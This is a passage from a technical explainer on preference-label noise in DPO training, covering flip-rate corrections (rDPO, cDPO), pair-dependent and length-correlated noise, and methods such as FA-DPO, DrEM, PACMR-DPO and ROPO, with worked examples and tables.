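The guarantee requires that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards and parameters are bounded. The responses must come from the reference model and vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. The language model must be log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. For a real language model, this would roughly mean training only the last layer. Chowdhury and colleagues have a more general bound for neural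 networks, but it includes an error that more labels cannot eliminate.

The proof assumes that ε is known, below 50% and the same for all pairs. The terms with B cancel only if the rate in the loss matches the rate at which the labels flip. If some pairs flip at 5% and others at 35%, no single ε matches both. The next section covers this case.

### Choosing the flip rate

In practice nobody knows ε, so developers have to pick a value. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, leaves the choice to the user. An older version of the *TRL documentation* describes one setting for both cDPO and rDPO, with a default of zero, which applies no correction. A newer page, *DPO Trainer*, lists the range for rDPO as at least zero and less than 0.5, and doesn't recommend a particular value.

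Chowdhury and colleagues tried setting the flip rate to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each value, they measured how often the trained model's implicit reward ranked test pairs in the same order as the labels. Agreement was highest at 10%. Liang and colleagues and others quote a much higher range, 20–40%, but that range also counts near ties and differences of taste.

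That doesn't show that 10% of the labels are flips, because ranking accuracy is a poor measure of ε. With plenty of labels and uniform noise, every flip rate below 50% leads to the same ranking, so the test mostly shows which value trains best on a limited dataset. Also, 10% was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better.

Comparing held-out losses would not be reliable for choosing ε in rDPO, because an ε that is too high can still give a lower loss. Losses under the exact likelihood are easier to compare across values of ε, because they are always −log of the probability of the reported label. A developer can therefore fit ε along with the model. The estimate would come mainly from the easy pairs, where flips are easiest to distinguish from close calls.

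The effect of assuming the wrong flip rate depends on whether the assumed rate is too high or too low. The next table shows this for the earlier pair with a true preference of 90% and a true flip rate of 20%, again with many labels.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference learned with cDPO | Preference learned with rDPO or the exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 90% |
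| 25% | 62% | 98% |
| 30% | 60% | 100%, with an infinite margin |

If the assumed rate is too low, rDPO and the exact likelihood remove only part of the bias, but the result is still better than with DPO. If it is too high, they exaggerate the preference. The annotators' labels go against the first response 26% of the time, so an assumed rate of 30% implies more contradictions than the data contain, and no finite margin fits the labels. For a pair on which all annotators would agree without slips, any overestimate rules out a finite margin. With cDPO, a higher assumed rate only moves the preference closer to 50%.

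Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods on six small classification datasets with flip rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy fell as the error grew but usually stayed close to what it was with the correct rate, and they concluded that the methods are fairly robust. But accuracy depends only on which class the model predicts, so a prediction of 98% counts the same as one of 90%. That difference matters in DPO because the margin determines how far the trained model moves from the reference. A developer who is unsure of the flip rate is therefore safer with a low estimate than a high one when using rDPO or the exact likelihood.

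## When does noise that varies by pair mislead the learner?

Suppose annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time on each of two pairs. Labels on the first pair never flip, but labels on the second flip 30% of the time, perhaps because its responses are long and tedious to read. The better response then wins in 90% of the labels on the first pair, but only 66% on the second.

The next table shows the margins that a model would learn from a very large number of labels. The corrected losses use a flip rate of 15%, the average of the two rates.

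| Loss | Clean pair | Noisy pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| cDPO with 15% | 1.27 | 0.46 |
| rDPO or exact likelihood with 15% | infinite | 0.99 |
| Exact likelihood with each pair's own rate | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The true gap is 2.20 for both pairs, so DPO learns very different margins for equally clear preferences. Correcting with the average noise rate of 15% makes the difference larger. It implies a true preference probability of (0.90 − 0.15)/0.7 = 1.07 for the clean pair and (0.66 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.73 for the noisy one. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the loss on the clean pair keeps falling however large the margin gets. This happens at any assumed rate of 10% or more, but correcting the noisy pair requires a rate of 30%.

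### What survives without any correction

DPO does at least pick the right winner in both pairs. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that this holds in general. Their subject is ordinary classification, but the proof carries over if we treat the pair as the item and the winning response as its class. Let q be the true preference probability, ε the pair's own flip rate and q′ the share of labels that report the preference. The formula for flips can be rearranged as

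q′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) · (q − 1/2).

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so flips move the reported share q′ from q towards 50% but never across it. This holds for each pair separately, however the flip rates vary below one half. With enough labels, a model that can fit every pair separately will order each pair correctly, even if nobody knows the flip rates.

Noisier labels still make learning harder. Menon and colleagues show that a model's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where ε is the highest flip rate in the data. This factor is 2.5 when the highest flip rate is 30% and 10 when it is 45%.

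Only a 50% cut-off on observed support corresponds to the same true support at every flip rate. A developer who wants to keep pairs with at least 80% true support would need a cut-off of 80% for pairs without flips and 62% for pairs with a flip rate of 30%. A single cut-off of 80% would keep the clean pair in the example and discard the noisy one.

The proof also requires the flip rate to be the same whichever response the annotator prefers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with two flip rates per pair, one for each direction. Suppose annotators who prefer the shorter response pick the longer one by mistake 30% of the time, and the opposite mistake never happens. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter response, only 42% of the labels will favour it. Most labels will then favour the longer response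 even though both flip rates are below one half, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that unequal flip rates can be made equal by swapping the two responses. This works if the bias depends on position. If labels flip 10% of the time when the annotator prefers the left response and 30% when they prefer the right one, then putting the responses in random order makes the average rate 20% for each response. But swapping doesn't remove a bias towards length, because the longer response is longer in either position.

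In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers chose the better document only 43.7% of the time when the weaker one was longer, which may be an example of this. If most lawyers would have chosen the better document in each pair without error, a flip rate that was the same for every pair and below one half could not have brought the share below 50%.

### When the order of preferences survives

Noise can make a stronger preference look weaker than another even when it leaves the winner of each pair unchanged. If a pair with a true preference of 80% has no flips and a pair with a true preference of 90% has a flip rate of 30%, the observed preferences are 80% and 66%. The order reverses whenever the second pair's flip rate exceeds 12.5%.

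Menon and colleagues give conditions that rule this out, so that a pair with a higher true preference always has a higher reported share. The flip rate can depend only on a score that rises with the true preference probability, such as the reward gap, and it must never increase as the preference moves away from 50%. If flips in the two directions have different rates, the difference between the rates must not increase with the score.

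Noise that depends only on the size of the gap meets these conditions as long as easier pairs don't flip more often. Like uniform flips, it preserves the order of the preferences but distorts the distances between them.

Whether this distortion matters depends on how developers use the rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers annotators whose accuracy depends on the gap, and argues that a reward model needs only to order responses correctly, without calibrated probabilities, if its only job is to choose the best of several samples. DPO also depends on the size of the margins, and compressed margins keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

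If noise depends only on the gap, a learner can also estimate the distorted curve instead of assuming a logistic one. Menon and colleagues tested Isotron, an algorithm that fits a linear score together with a rising curve from scores to probabilities. They flipped labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly near the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, Isotron classified 95.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a least-squares model. With 45% flipped, the figures were 80.9% and 68.7%. At such rates the correct label is in principle still more likely than the wrong one, but a finite dataset may not be enough to identify it.

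### Noise tied to length or style

A model scores all pairs with the same parameters, so it can't fit each pair separately. If the noise correlates with a visible feature of the responses, the model can therefore learn something false about that feature.

Suppose people care only about quality, and a response that is one point better wins 90% of the time. A simple reward model scores each response as

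a · quality + b · length.

The correct weights are a = 2.20 and b = 0. In every training pair one response is a point better. In half of the pairs, the better response is also one unit longer, and no labels flip. In the other half, it is one unit shorter, and 30% of the labels flip because annotators mistake length for substance. The reported shares are 90% and 66%, as in the first example, and the model fits them exactly if

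a + b = 2.20 and a − b = 0.66.

This gives a = 1.43 and b = 0.77, so the model has learned to reward length. It gives the longer of two equally good responses a 68% chance of winning. If one response is a point better but two units shorter than another, the model ranks it lower, though 90% of people would prefer it. Yet the majority label was right for every pair in the training data.

Uniform noise would not have this effect. With a flip rate of 15% on all pairs, the model would learn a = 1.27 and b = 0. Noise that depends only on the gap would also leave b at zero, because all the pairs in this example have the same gap. Correcting for a single flip rate doesn't help. With an assumed rate of 5%, rDPO or the exact likelihood would raise the weight on length from 0.77 to 1.04, a larger relative increase than in the weight on quality.

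Noise can also mislead a shared model when it doesn't depend on which response is longer. Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset are casual questions, where 70% of people prefer the more detailed response, and half are coding tasks, where 80% prefer the briefer one. A model that has to treat both alike should prefer brevity, since only 45% of all choices favour detail. If 30% of the labels on coding tasks flip, the overall share for detail rises to 54%, and the model learns to prefer detail. Menon and colleagues show why this happens with a simple linear loss, under which each pair's influence is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the chance that its label flips. Uniform noise weakens all pairs equally, so it can't change the balance. A large language model can easily tell coding from conversation, so this is more of a danger for distinctions that the model has not learned to make.

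Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which labels flip exactly where a second criterion disagrees with the true one. If the second criterion were length, every clear pair would be labelled as though annotators cared only about length. Even if the affected pairs are a small minority of the dataset, their flip rate is 100%, so the guarantee for majorities doesn't apply. The flipped labels pull DPO towards the second criterion. Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO (described in a later section), starts from a DPO fit and would stay close to the same wrong answer.

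### Mislabelling and uncertainty

These examples assume unlimited labels and training that runs until the loss stops falling. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study short training runs on a limited number of labels and compare two kinds of noise. In mislabelled data, every label flips with the same probability ε. In uncertain data, the label is correct with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the reward gap and ω is a noise scale, so most errors fall on pairs with a small gap.

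Their theory covers a simplified language model that answers each prompt with one of two tokens. The model turns prompts into vectors, which form two clusters with opposite correct answers, and training changes only the last layer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) ),

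where d is the number of dimensions of the vectors, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It only limits when the bound applies, because ε must stay below 1/2 by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√N for N labels. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which is the same dependence on ε as in the guarantee for rDPO. As ε approaches 1/2, the error rate rises to 50% in roughly a straight line.

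Im and Li prove almost the same guarantee for uncertain data. They convert ω into an equivalent flip rate, and the remaining difference shrinks as the dimension d grows, becoming negligible for a model like Llama, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions. In this setting, it hardly matters whether errors are uniform or concentrated on close pairs, which agrees with the simulations by Gao and colleagues.

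The researchers also trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. The model's vectors separated the two answers much more clearly in one set than in the other, and accuracy on that set stayed steady up to a higher flip rate under both kinds of noise. The answers were at most six tokens long, whereas the usual comparison is between two long responses.

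Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. They give only a short argument for this, and the extension can't hold for every kind of varying noise. The proof relies on flipped examples being spread evenly around the centre of each cluster, apart from differences along the line between the clusters. In the length example, the average flip rate was only 15%, but the model still learned to rank some new pairs wrongly. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the margin, so the margin can still be distorted, as in the first table.

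### Why labels alone don't reveal the flip rate

This is hard to fix by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair, because many combinations of gap and flip rate produce the same labels. The table shows four combinations under which 66% of labels would favor the better response. The last column gives the chance that one person would give the same answer twice, if their preference stayed the same and their slips were independent.

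| True preference | True gap | Flip rate | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.66 | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 18% | 70% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 30% | 58% |
| 100% | infinite | 34% | 55% |

With one label, a developer doesn't know that the share is 66%. Asking a thousand people once each would reveal the share but not which row applies. Asking the same people twice would reveal the row, because how often each person's two answers match depends only on the flip rate. The developer could then calculate the true preference from the flip rate and the reported share.

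If the two directions have different flip rates, three independent answers per pair can be enough to identify those rates, but two cannot. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a proof of this for noisy labels. The proof assumes that all three labels are noisy versions of the same true label. For preferences, this means the answers must come from the same person, or from people who would agree if they made no mistakes.

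Even repeated answers can't distinguish the rows if the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model comes from passing moods. Each answer would then be independent of the last, and people would give the same answer again 55% of the time in every row.

The alternative is to restrict how the noise can vary. If the flip rate is the same for all pairs, the easy ones reveal it, as explained earlier. If it varies only with the gap, Menon and colleagues show how to calculate it from the reported share q′ and the true preference q at each gap:

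ε = (q′ − q) / (1 − 2q).

For q = 0.9 and q′ = 0.66, the formula gives a flip rate of 30%. But using it requires knowing the true preference curve in advance. That is reasonable when clean labels would have no randomness, as with clearly written digits. In preference data, the scale of the rewards is unknown, so doubling every reward gap and raising the flip rates to match would fit the labels equally well. The flip rate therefore has to be restricted further, for example by assuming that it depends only on a few recorded features of the pair.

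### The limit on detecting flips

Many methods try to identify the flipped labels themselves, which is harder than estimating how common they are. Luo and colleagues calculate the best that any method could do with one label per pair. They assume that the true margin d is known, which favours the method, and that a flip is as likely as a correct label. Without a flip, the label names the worse response with probability σ(−|d|). With a flip, it does so with probability σ(|d|). The best test is to call the label a flip whenever it names the worse response, and this test is wrong with probability

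1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The error is 45% at a margin of 0.2, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. In practice, flips are less common than correct labels, so calling a label a flip requires stronger evidence. At a flip rate of 20%, Bayes' rule makes a flip more likely than not only if the label contradicts a margin above log 4, or about 1.39. Below that margin, the label is more likely to be an ordinary close call, so the best strategy is never to call it a flip.

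Finding every flip in a large dataset is much harder still. With n pairs of margin d, the expected number of mistakes is about n · e^(−|d|), which falls below one only when |d| exceeds log n. Luo and colleagues prove that if all margins are at least slightly larger than log n, the best test recovers every flip with probability approaching 1 as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some limit, that probability approaches zero for any method. The proof of the second result assumes that half of the labels are flips, but the same reasoning works for lower rates.

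For 60,000 pairs, log n is 11. At a margin of 11, only about one annotator in 60,000 would choose the worse response without a flip, and few real comparisons are that clear. With 10,000 pairs at a margin of 3, even the best test would misclassify about 470 labels.

A method that uses the exact likelihood with the correct flip rates learns the right preferences without identifying which labels are wrong. According to Luo and colleagues, clear pairs mainly determine which features the model should reward, and close pairs determine the scale of the rewards. Frequent flips on close pairs therefore bias any estimate of the scale.

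Reliability weights between 0 and 1 are harder to estimate than outright flips. A weight of 0.7 means that repeated annotations would match the true preference 70% of the time, and one label is only a single draw. Luo and colleagues therefore prove their guarantees only for true weights of 0 and 1, and note that estimating values in between would require repeated labels or further assumptions.

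## How can a flip probability be estimated from a pair's features?

A developer can't estimate a pair's flip rate from one label, but can pool labels from many pairs if the rate depends on a few measurable features. For example, if labels on long responses flip more often, thousands of pairs with long responses provide evidence about the same rate. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), which Xu and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, is the most direct attempt to use this idea.

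### How FA-DPO works

FA-DPO trains two models on the same labels. The language model's implicit rewards give p, the probability that the annotator really prefers y⁺. A much smaller model gives ε, the probability that something then flipped the label. The loss is the exact likelihood from earlier, with a separate ε for each pair:

−log( (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) ), where ε = σ( w₀ + w · h ).

Here h is a list of six features and w holds their weights. The features are

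- length: the average length of the two responses, and the absolute difference
- perplexity, or how improbable the model finds a text: the average log-probability of the two responses, and the absolute difference
- margin: the average implicit reward, and the absolute difference.

Xu and colleagues expect long or improbable text to be harder to judge, and they use the margin as a sign of how clearly the model separates the responses. Their perplexity formula sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so its value also depends on length.

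Swapping the two responses leaves all six features unchanged. This is deliberate, since a flip reverses the recorded order, but it also makes the flip rate the same whichever response the annotator prefers.

Training has three steps:

1. Train the language model with ordinary DPO for a while, as a warm-up.
2. Hold the language model fixed and update the flip model on some batches of pairs.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the language model with the corrected loss, then return to step 2.

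The warm-up relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A briefly trained model may therefore predict the true preferences better than a fully trained one.

### How the flip rate changes the update

The probability of the reported label is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to p is −(1 − 2ε) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p), and p itself grows with the margin at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and dropping the minus sign gives the earlier weight for the exact likelihood:

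(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε) p / ( (1 − 2ε) p + ε ).

The first factor is DPO's own weight. The table shows the product for four flip rates.

| Model's probability for the reported label | ε = 0 | ε = 20% | ε = 50% | ε = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.21 |

With ε = 0, the method is DPO. For flip rates between 0 and 50%, only the second factor of the weight increases with the model's confidence in the label, although Xu and colleagues write that the weight itself does. At a flip rate of 20%, the whole weight peaks when the model gives the label a probability of 33%, and falls at higher probabilities.

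At a flip rate of 50%, the label carries no information and the pair has no effect on training. Above 50%, the weight is negative, so training raises the probability of the response labeled worse. A label with a flip rate of 80% has the same effect as the opposite label with a flip rate of 20%.

The logistic function isn't capped at one half, so the flip model can extrapolate to flip rates above 50%. Suppose it learns w₀ = −2 and adds 0.5 for every 100 words of average length. The flip rate is then 27% at 200 words, 50% at 400 and 73% at 600, so FA-DPO reverses the labels on the longest pairs. Rates this high make sense if someone has tampered with the data or swapped two columns, but they are hard to believe if the errors come from tired annotators, who should do no worse than guess.

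### Two theorems that depend on each other

Xu and colleagues prove one theorem about each model. The first is that minimising FA-DPO's loss on noisy labels gives the same preferences as minimising the DPO loss on clean ones. As with a single flip rate, this relies on inverting the flip formula, which is possible unless ε is exactly 50%. But the result holds only if the loss uses each pair's true flip rate. For the noisy pair from the previous section, with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 30%, estimating the flip rate at 33% would raise the learned preference to 97%.

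The second theorem shows that gradient descent converges quickly to the flip model's correct feature weights if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. The proof also assumes that every true preference probability is at least some fixed distance from 50%. Near ties violate this assumption, but they do little harm as long as clear pairs are also present, because clear pairs provide most of the evidence about flips. At a flip rate of 20%, a label on a pair with a gap of 3 carries more than 100 times as much information about the flip rate as one on a pair with a gap of 0.2.

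The paper describes fitting the flip model as a convex logistic regression, which would have no false minima. The fit would be convex if p were always 0 or 1. Otherwise the loss levels off as ε approaches 0 or 1, which a convex function with a minimum in between can't do. The proof establishes the necessary curvature only near the right answer.

The first theorem assumes the true flip rates are known and the second assumes the true preferences are known, but FA-DPO has to estimate each from the other. Neither theorem covers training the two models together.

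### What breaks the circle

A simple case shows when the alternating updates can work. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are short, like the clean pair in the previous section, and half are long, like the noisy one. The true preference is 90% for every pair, but flips lower the reported share to 66% on long pairs.

If the language model must use the same preference probability for short and long pairs, the warm-up sets it to the average, 78%. Labels on long pairs agree with the model's preference less often than this, so the flip model estimates a flip rate of 21% for them. Labels on short pairs agree more often, so their estimated flip rate goes to zero. With these rates, the language model's preference probability rises to 88%. Further rounds bring it to 90% and the flip rate on long pairs to 30%, which are the correct values.

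If the language model can treat the two kinds of pair differently, the warm-up can fit 90% for short pairs and 66% for long ones. The flip model then has nothing left to explain, so it sets ε to zero everywhere and FA-DPO stays at DPO's answer. The same happens if the warm-up runs so long that the language model memorises every label.

Breaking the circularity therefore requires restricting the language model so that its preferences are less free to vary with length than the flip rate is. FA-DPO doesn't impose this restriction, so the restriction has to come from the shared parameters and a short warm-up.

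Even in the favourable case, the result depends on where training starts. A preference of 95%, with flip rates of 6% on short pairs and 32% on long ones, would fit the same labels equally well. Training stops at 90% because the estimated preference starts below that value and rises to it, and 90% is correct only because the short pairs happen to have no flipped labels.

Pairs of varying difficulty would help estimate the flip probability ε, because the share of labels favoring the better response should level off at 1 − ε as the choice becomes more obvious. If it levels off at 70% for long pairs and at 95% for short ones, the flip rates are 30% and 5%. This method requires pairs of every length in which one response is obviously better, and a measure of difficulty that the flips haven't distorted.

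The warm-up also steers training away from a solution with every preference reversed. Luo and colleagues point out that reversing every label and every reliability weight leaves the objective of their method, RW-DPO, unchanged. FA-DPO with length features has the same symmetry, since a model with all preferences reversed and every ε replaced by 1 − ε gives the reported labels the same probabilities. Starting from DPO favours the solution that trusts most labels. In an ablation with 20% injected flips, FA-DPO ranked 97–99% of test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

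### The model's own margin as a feature

The margin features make the two models harder to separate. Suppose no labels flip and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A developer might instead fit a model that doubles every margin and sets the flip rate to σ(−0.9 − 0.33 · |doubled margin|), which falls from 29% for ties to 5% at a doubled margin of 6. This fit is wrong, but it predicts the share of labels favoring each response to within two percentage points at every true margin. The developer could easily accept it, and the trained model would then move much further from the reference model than the labels justify.

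The combination also assigns the highest flip rates to near ties. Xu and colleagues say this is useful because a flip rate of 50% filters out ambiguous pairs with small margins. But the combination counts the errors on those pairs twice, as explained earlier.

The perplexity and margin features change as the language model trains, but the derivation of the weight treats ε as fixed. The researchers' experiments give little evidence of how much this matters, because the flip model was given only the length features when they injected flips, and all six features only on data where nobody knows which labels are wrong.

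### DrEM: flip rates from the errors in scores

A developer can avoid this circularity by measuring the noise with other data. *DrEM* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for video recommendation at the Chinese company Kuaishou. One model predicts how likely a user is to respond to each video in several ways, such as liking, following or commenting. A second model combines these predictions into a ranking. It learns from pairs in which the video with the higher predicted likelihood of a response is treated as preferred, so a flip means that the first model put the two videos in the wrong order.

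DrEM converts each predicted rate into log-odds, z, and assumes that z equals the true log-odds plus an independent normal error with variance v. For a pair in which video i has the higher score, the estimated flip rate is

ε = Φ( −(zᵢ − zⱼ) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ) ).

If the scores differ by 1 and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the flip rate is 24%. Halving both standard deviations lowers it to 8%. The rate can't exceed 50%, because the label always follows the higher score.

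DrEM estimates the variances from records of what users did. It groups videos with similar predictions and compares the average predicted rate with the share of users who responded. Under its assumptions, noise in the log-odds makes the real rate closer to 50% than the predicted rate. If the predicted rate is 10% but 15% of users respond, the formula gives the noise a standard deviation of about 1.2.

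This measures whether predictions are right on average within a group, not whether they are right for each video. If a model predicted 10% for a thousand videos, half with a true rate of 5% and half with 15%, the formula would give a variance of zero. If only 8% of users responded to videos with a prediction of 10%, it would give a negative variance.

DrEM then uses the rDPO loss with each pair's own flip rate ε. The amount added to each pair's weight, which is constant in rDPO, is now largest for the least reliable pairs. For a logistic loss, it is 0.09 at a flip rate of 8% and 4.5 at 45%.

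DrEM's flip rate also does not match its loss. The rDPO formula needs the probability that a label will flip, fixed in advance, but DrEM calculates ε from the observed scores, which already contain the error. If a developer knows nothing else about the true gap, this ε is the probability that the particular label is wrong. The expected loss on the correct label is then an average of the losses on the reported and reversed orders, as in cDPO, whereas the rDPO formula subtracts the reversed loss.

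If the estimate is too high, Huang and colleagues' corrected loss is worse than the uncorrected one, although they offer a proof that it is better for any estimate between 0 and 50%. With a true rate of 10% and an estimate of 40%, the expected corrected loss is 2.5 times the clean loss minus 1.5 times the reversed loss. Without correction, the expected loss is 0.9 times the clean loss plus 0.1 times the reversed loss, which is much closer to the clean loss. At this true rate, the correction helps only if the estimate is below about 17%.

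The method nevertheless did well in practice. The researchers added it to two existing ranking systems. After disturbing the inputs, they measured how well the rankings agreed with seven kinds of predicted behaviour. Agreement rose in all 14 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The corrected loss alone raised agreement in 13 of them. In a week-long test on live traffic, comments rose by 1.4% and follows by 1.2% on one system, while comments rose by 0.2% and follows by 0.5% on the other.

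The live test doesn't isolate the effect of the flip rates, because DrEM also trains the ranking to stay stable when its inputs change slightly. The researchers also didn't compare DrEM with a method that uses one flip rate for all pairs, so the gains could come from correcting for noise in general rather than from varying the rate by pair.

### Learning the weights directly

PACMR-DPO, the method in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, skips the flip rate and learns how much each pair should count. It starts from the earlier model with two flip rates per pair. Let q be the true preference for the first response and q′ its reported share. If labels for the first response get weight g₁ and labels for the second get g₂, weighted DPO learns the margin

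log( q′ / (1 − q′) ) + log( g₁ / g₂ ).

This equals the true gap when g₁/g₂ is the true odds divided by the reported odds. If the true preference is 90% and the reported share is 66%, labels for the better response need 4.6 times the weight of labels for the worse one. The right ratio can correct a pair on which most labels are wrong. But calculating this ratio requires the true preference, so PACMR-DPO has to learn the weights another way.

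A small neural network takes the pair's implicit reward margin m and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and returns two numbers, a and b. The pair's weight is σ(a·m + b). Before each update of this network, the method takes a trial weighted DPO step on the language model and measures whether it improves a second objective. Pairs whose updates also improve that objective gain weight.

The second objective would normally be the loss on a small set of clean labels. PACMR-DPO replaces the clean labels with a consistency test. It translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back, and leaves the responses unchanged. If the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of winning under the original prompt, it should prefer the same response under the back-translated prompt.

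The paper's proof that ideal weights recover the clean preferences assumes clean labels in the second objective, so it doesn't cover this replacement. A model that always prefers longer responses would easily pass the consistency test. In a check of the test, models trained without injected flips kept their preference after translation in 94% of the confident cases on summaries and 97% on dialogue, but matched the original labels in only 83% and 76%.

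The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on both tasks with uniform flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. GPT-5.1 then compared the model's responses to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. The table shows their results converted to win rates, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Method | Summaries, 20% / 30% / 40% flips | Dialogue, 20% / 30% / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39.1 / 37.8 / 42.6 | 39.6 / 39.6 / 45.4 |
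| rDPO | 66.4 / 70.7 / 70.6 | 62.6 / 66.3 / 61.1 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 72.1 / 76.5 / 68.3 | 72.5 / 74.7 / 60.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 73.8 / 76.3 / 74.8 | 72.4 / 80.4 / 62.0 |
| Same network, clean labels | 70.7 / 76.2 / 76.4 | 70.5 / 79.5 / 61.4 |

PACMR-DPO beat rDPO in all six settings, even though rDPO received the true flip rate. The lead was only one point in dialogue with 40% flips. Much of the improvement doesn't require the network, since weighting each pair by the model's probability for its label came within about two points of PACMR-DPO in four of the six settings. The consistency test did about as well as clean labels, although the clean sets had only 256 and 512 pairs.

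The learned weights separated flipped from correct labels best when flips were rare. On summaries with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.33 for flipped labels and 0.72 for correct ones. On dialogue with 40% flips, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52. All the flips were uniform, so the experiments don't test the model with two rates per pair that motivates the method.

### When length also affects quality

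The three methods make different assumptions about where errors come from.

| | FA-DPO | DrEM | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the flip rate or weight | Length, perplexity and implicit rewards | Score gap and error variances | Margin and sum of implicit rewards |
| Information besides the labels | None | Records of user behaviour | Translated prompts |
| Flip rates above 50% | Possible, and reverse the label | Impossible | Possible in theory, but no single label gets a negative weight |

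Length is difficult for all of them because it can affect both the true preference and the error rate, and a learner needs some way to tell these effects apart.

*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each input into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to the noise, and proves that a learner can identify the noise if it can recover the second part. For preference pairs, response length would have to belong to only one of these parts. Lewbel's *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification* offers a more hopeful result from economics. It shows that data can identify a model of choices between two options even when error rates depend on the observed features in unknown ways. But such results have their own conditions, and *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021)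 warns that the assumptions behind existing methods are often hard to verify.

More data could replace some of these assumptions. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) adds a confidence score to make the problem tractable. Preference datasets sometimes record how strongly an annotator preferred a response, but an annotator who was misled by length can still feel strongly about the choice.

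FA-DPO can't represent a bias towards longer responses. In the earlier example with separate weights for quality and length, the two responses always differed by the same amounts in length and quality, and labels flipped only when the better response was shorter. If average length is also the same, FA-DPO's length features are identical whether the better response is shorter or longer, and so is the absolute margin at the correct reward weights. The flip model would have to assign the same rate in both cases, and the language model would still learn to reward length.

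DrEM assumes that errors average out to zero. If the first model consistently overrated long videos, the resulting gaps could be large, and DrEM would treat some wrong labels as its most reliable.

PACMR-DPO allows a different flip rate in each direction, so its theory covers a length bias. But in practice, its network takes only the language model's own rewards as input. If the language model has learned to favour length, labels that agree with this preference get larger margins and usually larger weights, whether the preference is genuine or a mistake.

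## How can the model's own margin show which labels to distrust?

Like PACMR-DPO, several other methods leave out length and similar features. They judge a label by the margin that a partly trained model gives it.

Bayes' rule shows why the margin is informative. Suppose that flips are uniform with rate ε and that the model's margin m is right. The log-odds that a label is not a flip are then

log( (1 − ε) / ε ) + m.

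At a flip rate of 20%, the first term is 1.39, so a label with a margin of 2 has a 97% chance of being unflipped, and one with a margin of −3 has a 17% chance. Under these assumptions, this probability depends on the pair only through its margin.

In practice the margin comes from a model trained on the same labels, so training on a wrong label can raise that label's margin. Like FA-DPO's warm-up, these methods rely on networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual labels. The methods differ mainly in what they do with a suspect pair.

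### Reducing the pair's influence

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes the loss and also removes pairs. With p as the model's probability for the reported label, its loss for one pair is

4α / (1 + α)² · [ −log p + α (1 − p) ].

The first term in the square brackets is the DPO loss. The second term can't exceed α, however strongly the model contradicts the label. In the main experiments α is 14, so it is the second term that dominates.

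Liang and colleagues prove that uniform flips below 50% don't change the preference that minimises the second term. Averaged over many labels, this term is linear in the model's preference p, so it is lowest at 0% or 100%, whichever favours the majority. The full ROPO loss keeps some of this robustness. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, ROPO would learn 99% from a large number of clean labels and 97% if 20% of them were flipped, while DPO would learn 90% and 74%. But ROPO gains this stability by exaggerating preferences, so a true preference of 55% would become 79% even without flips.

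After a round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, trains on the rest, and repeats. Dropping a pair could lose a useful prompt, so it also generates new responses to the dropped prompts. It pairs each new response with each of the two originals, labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss.

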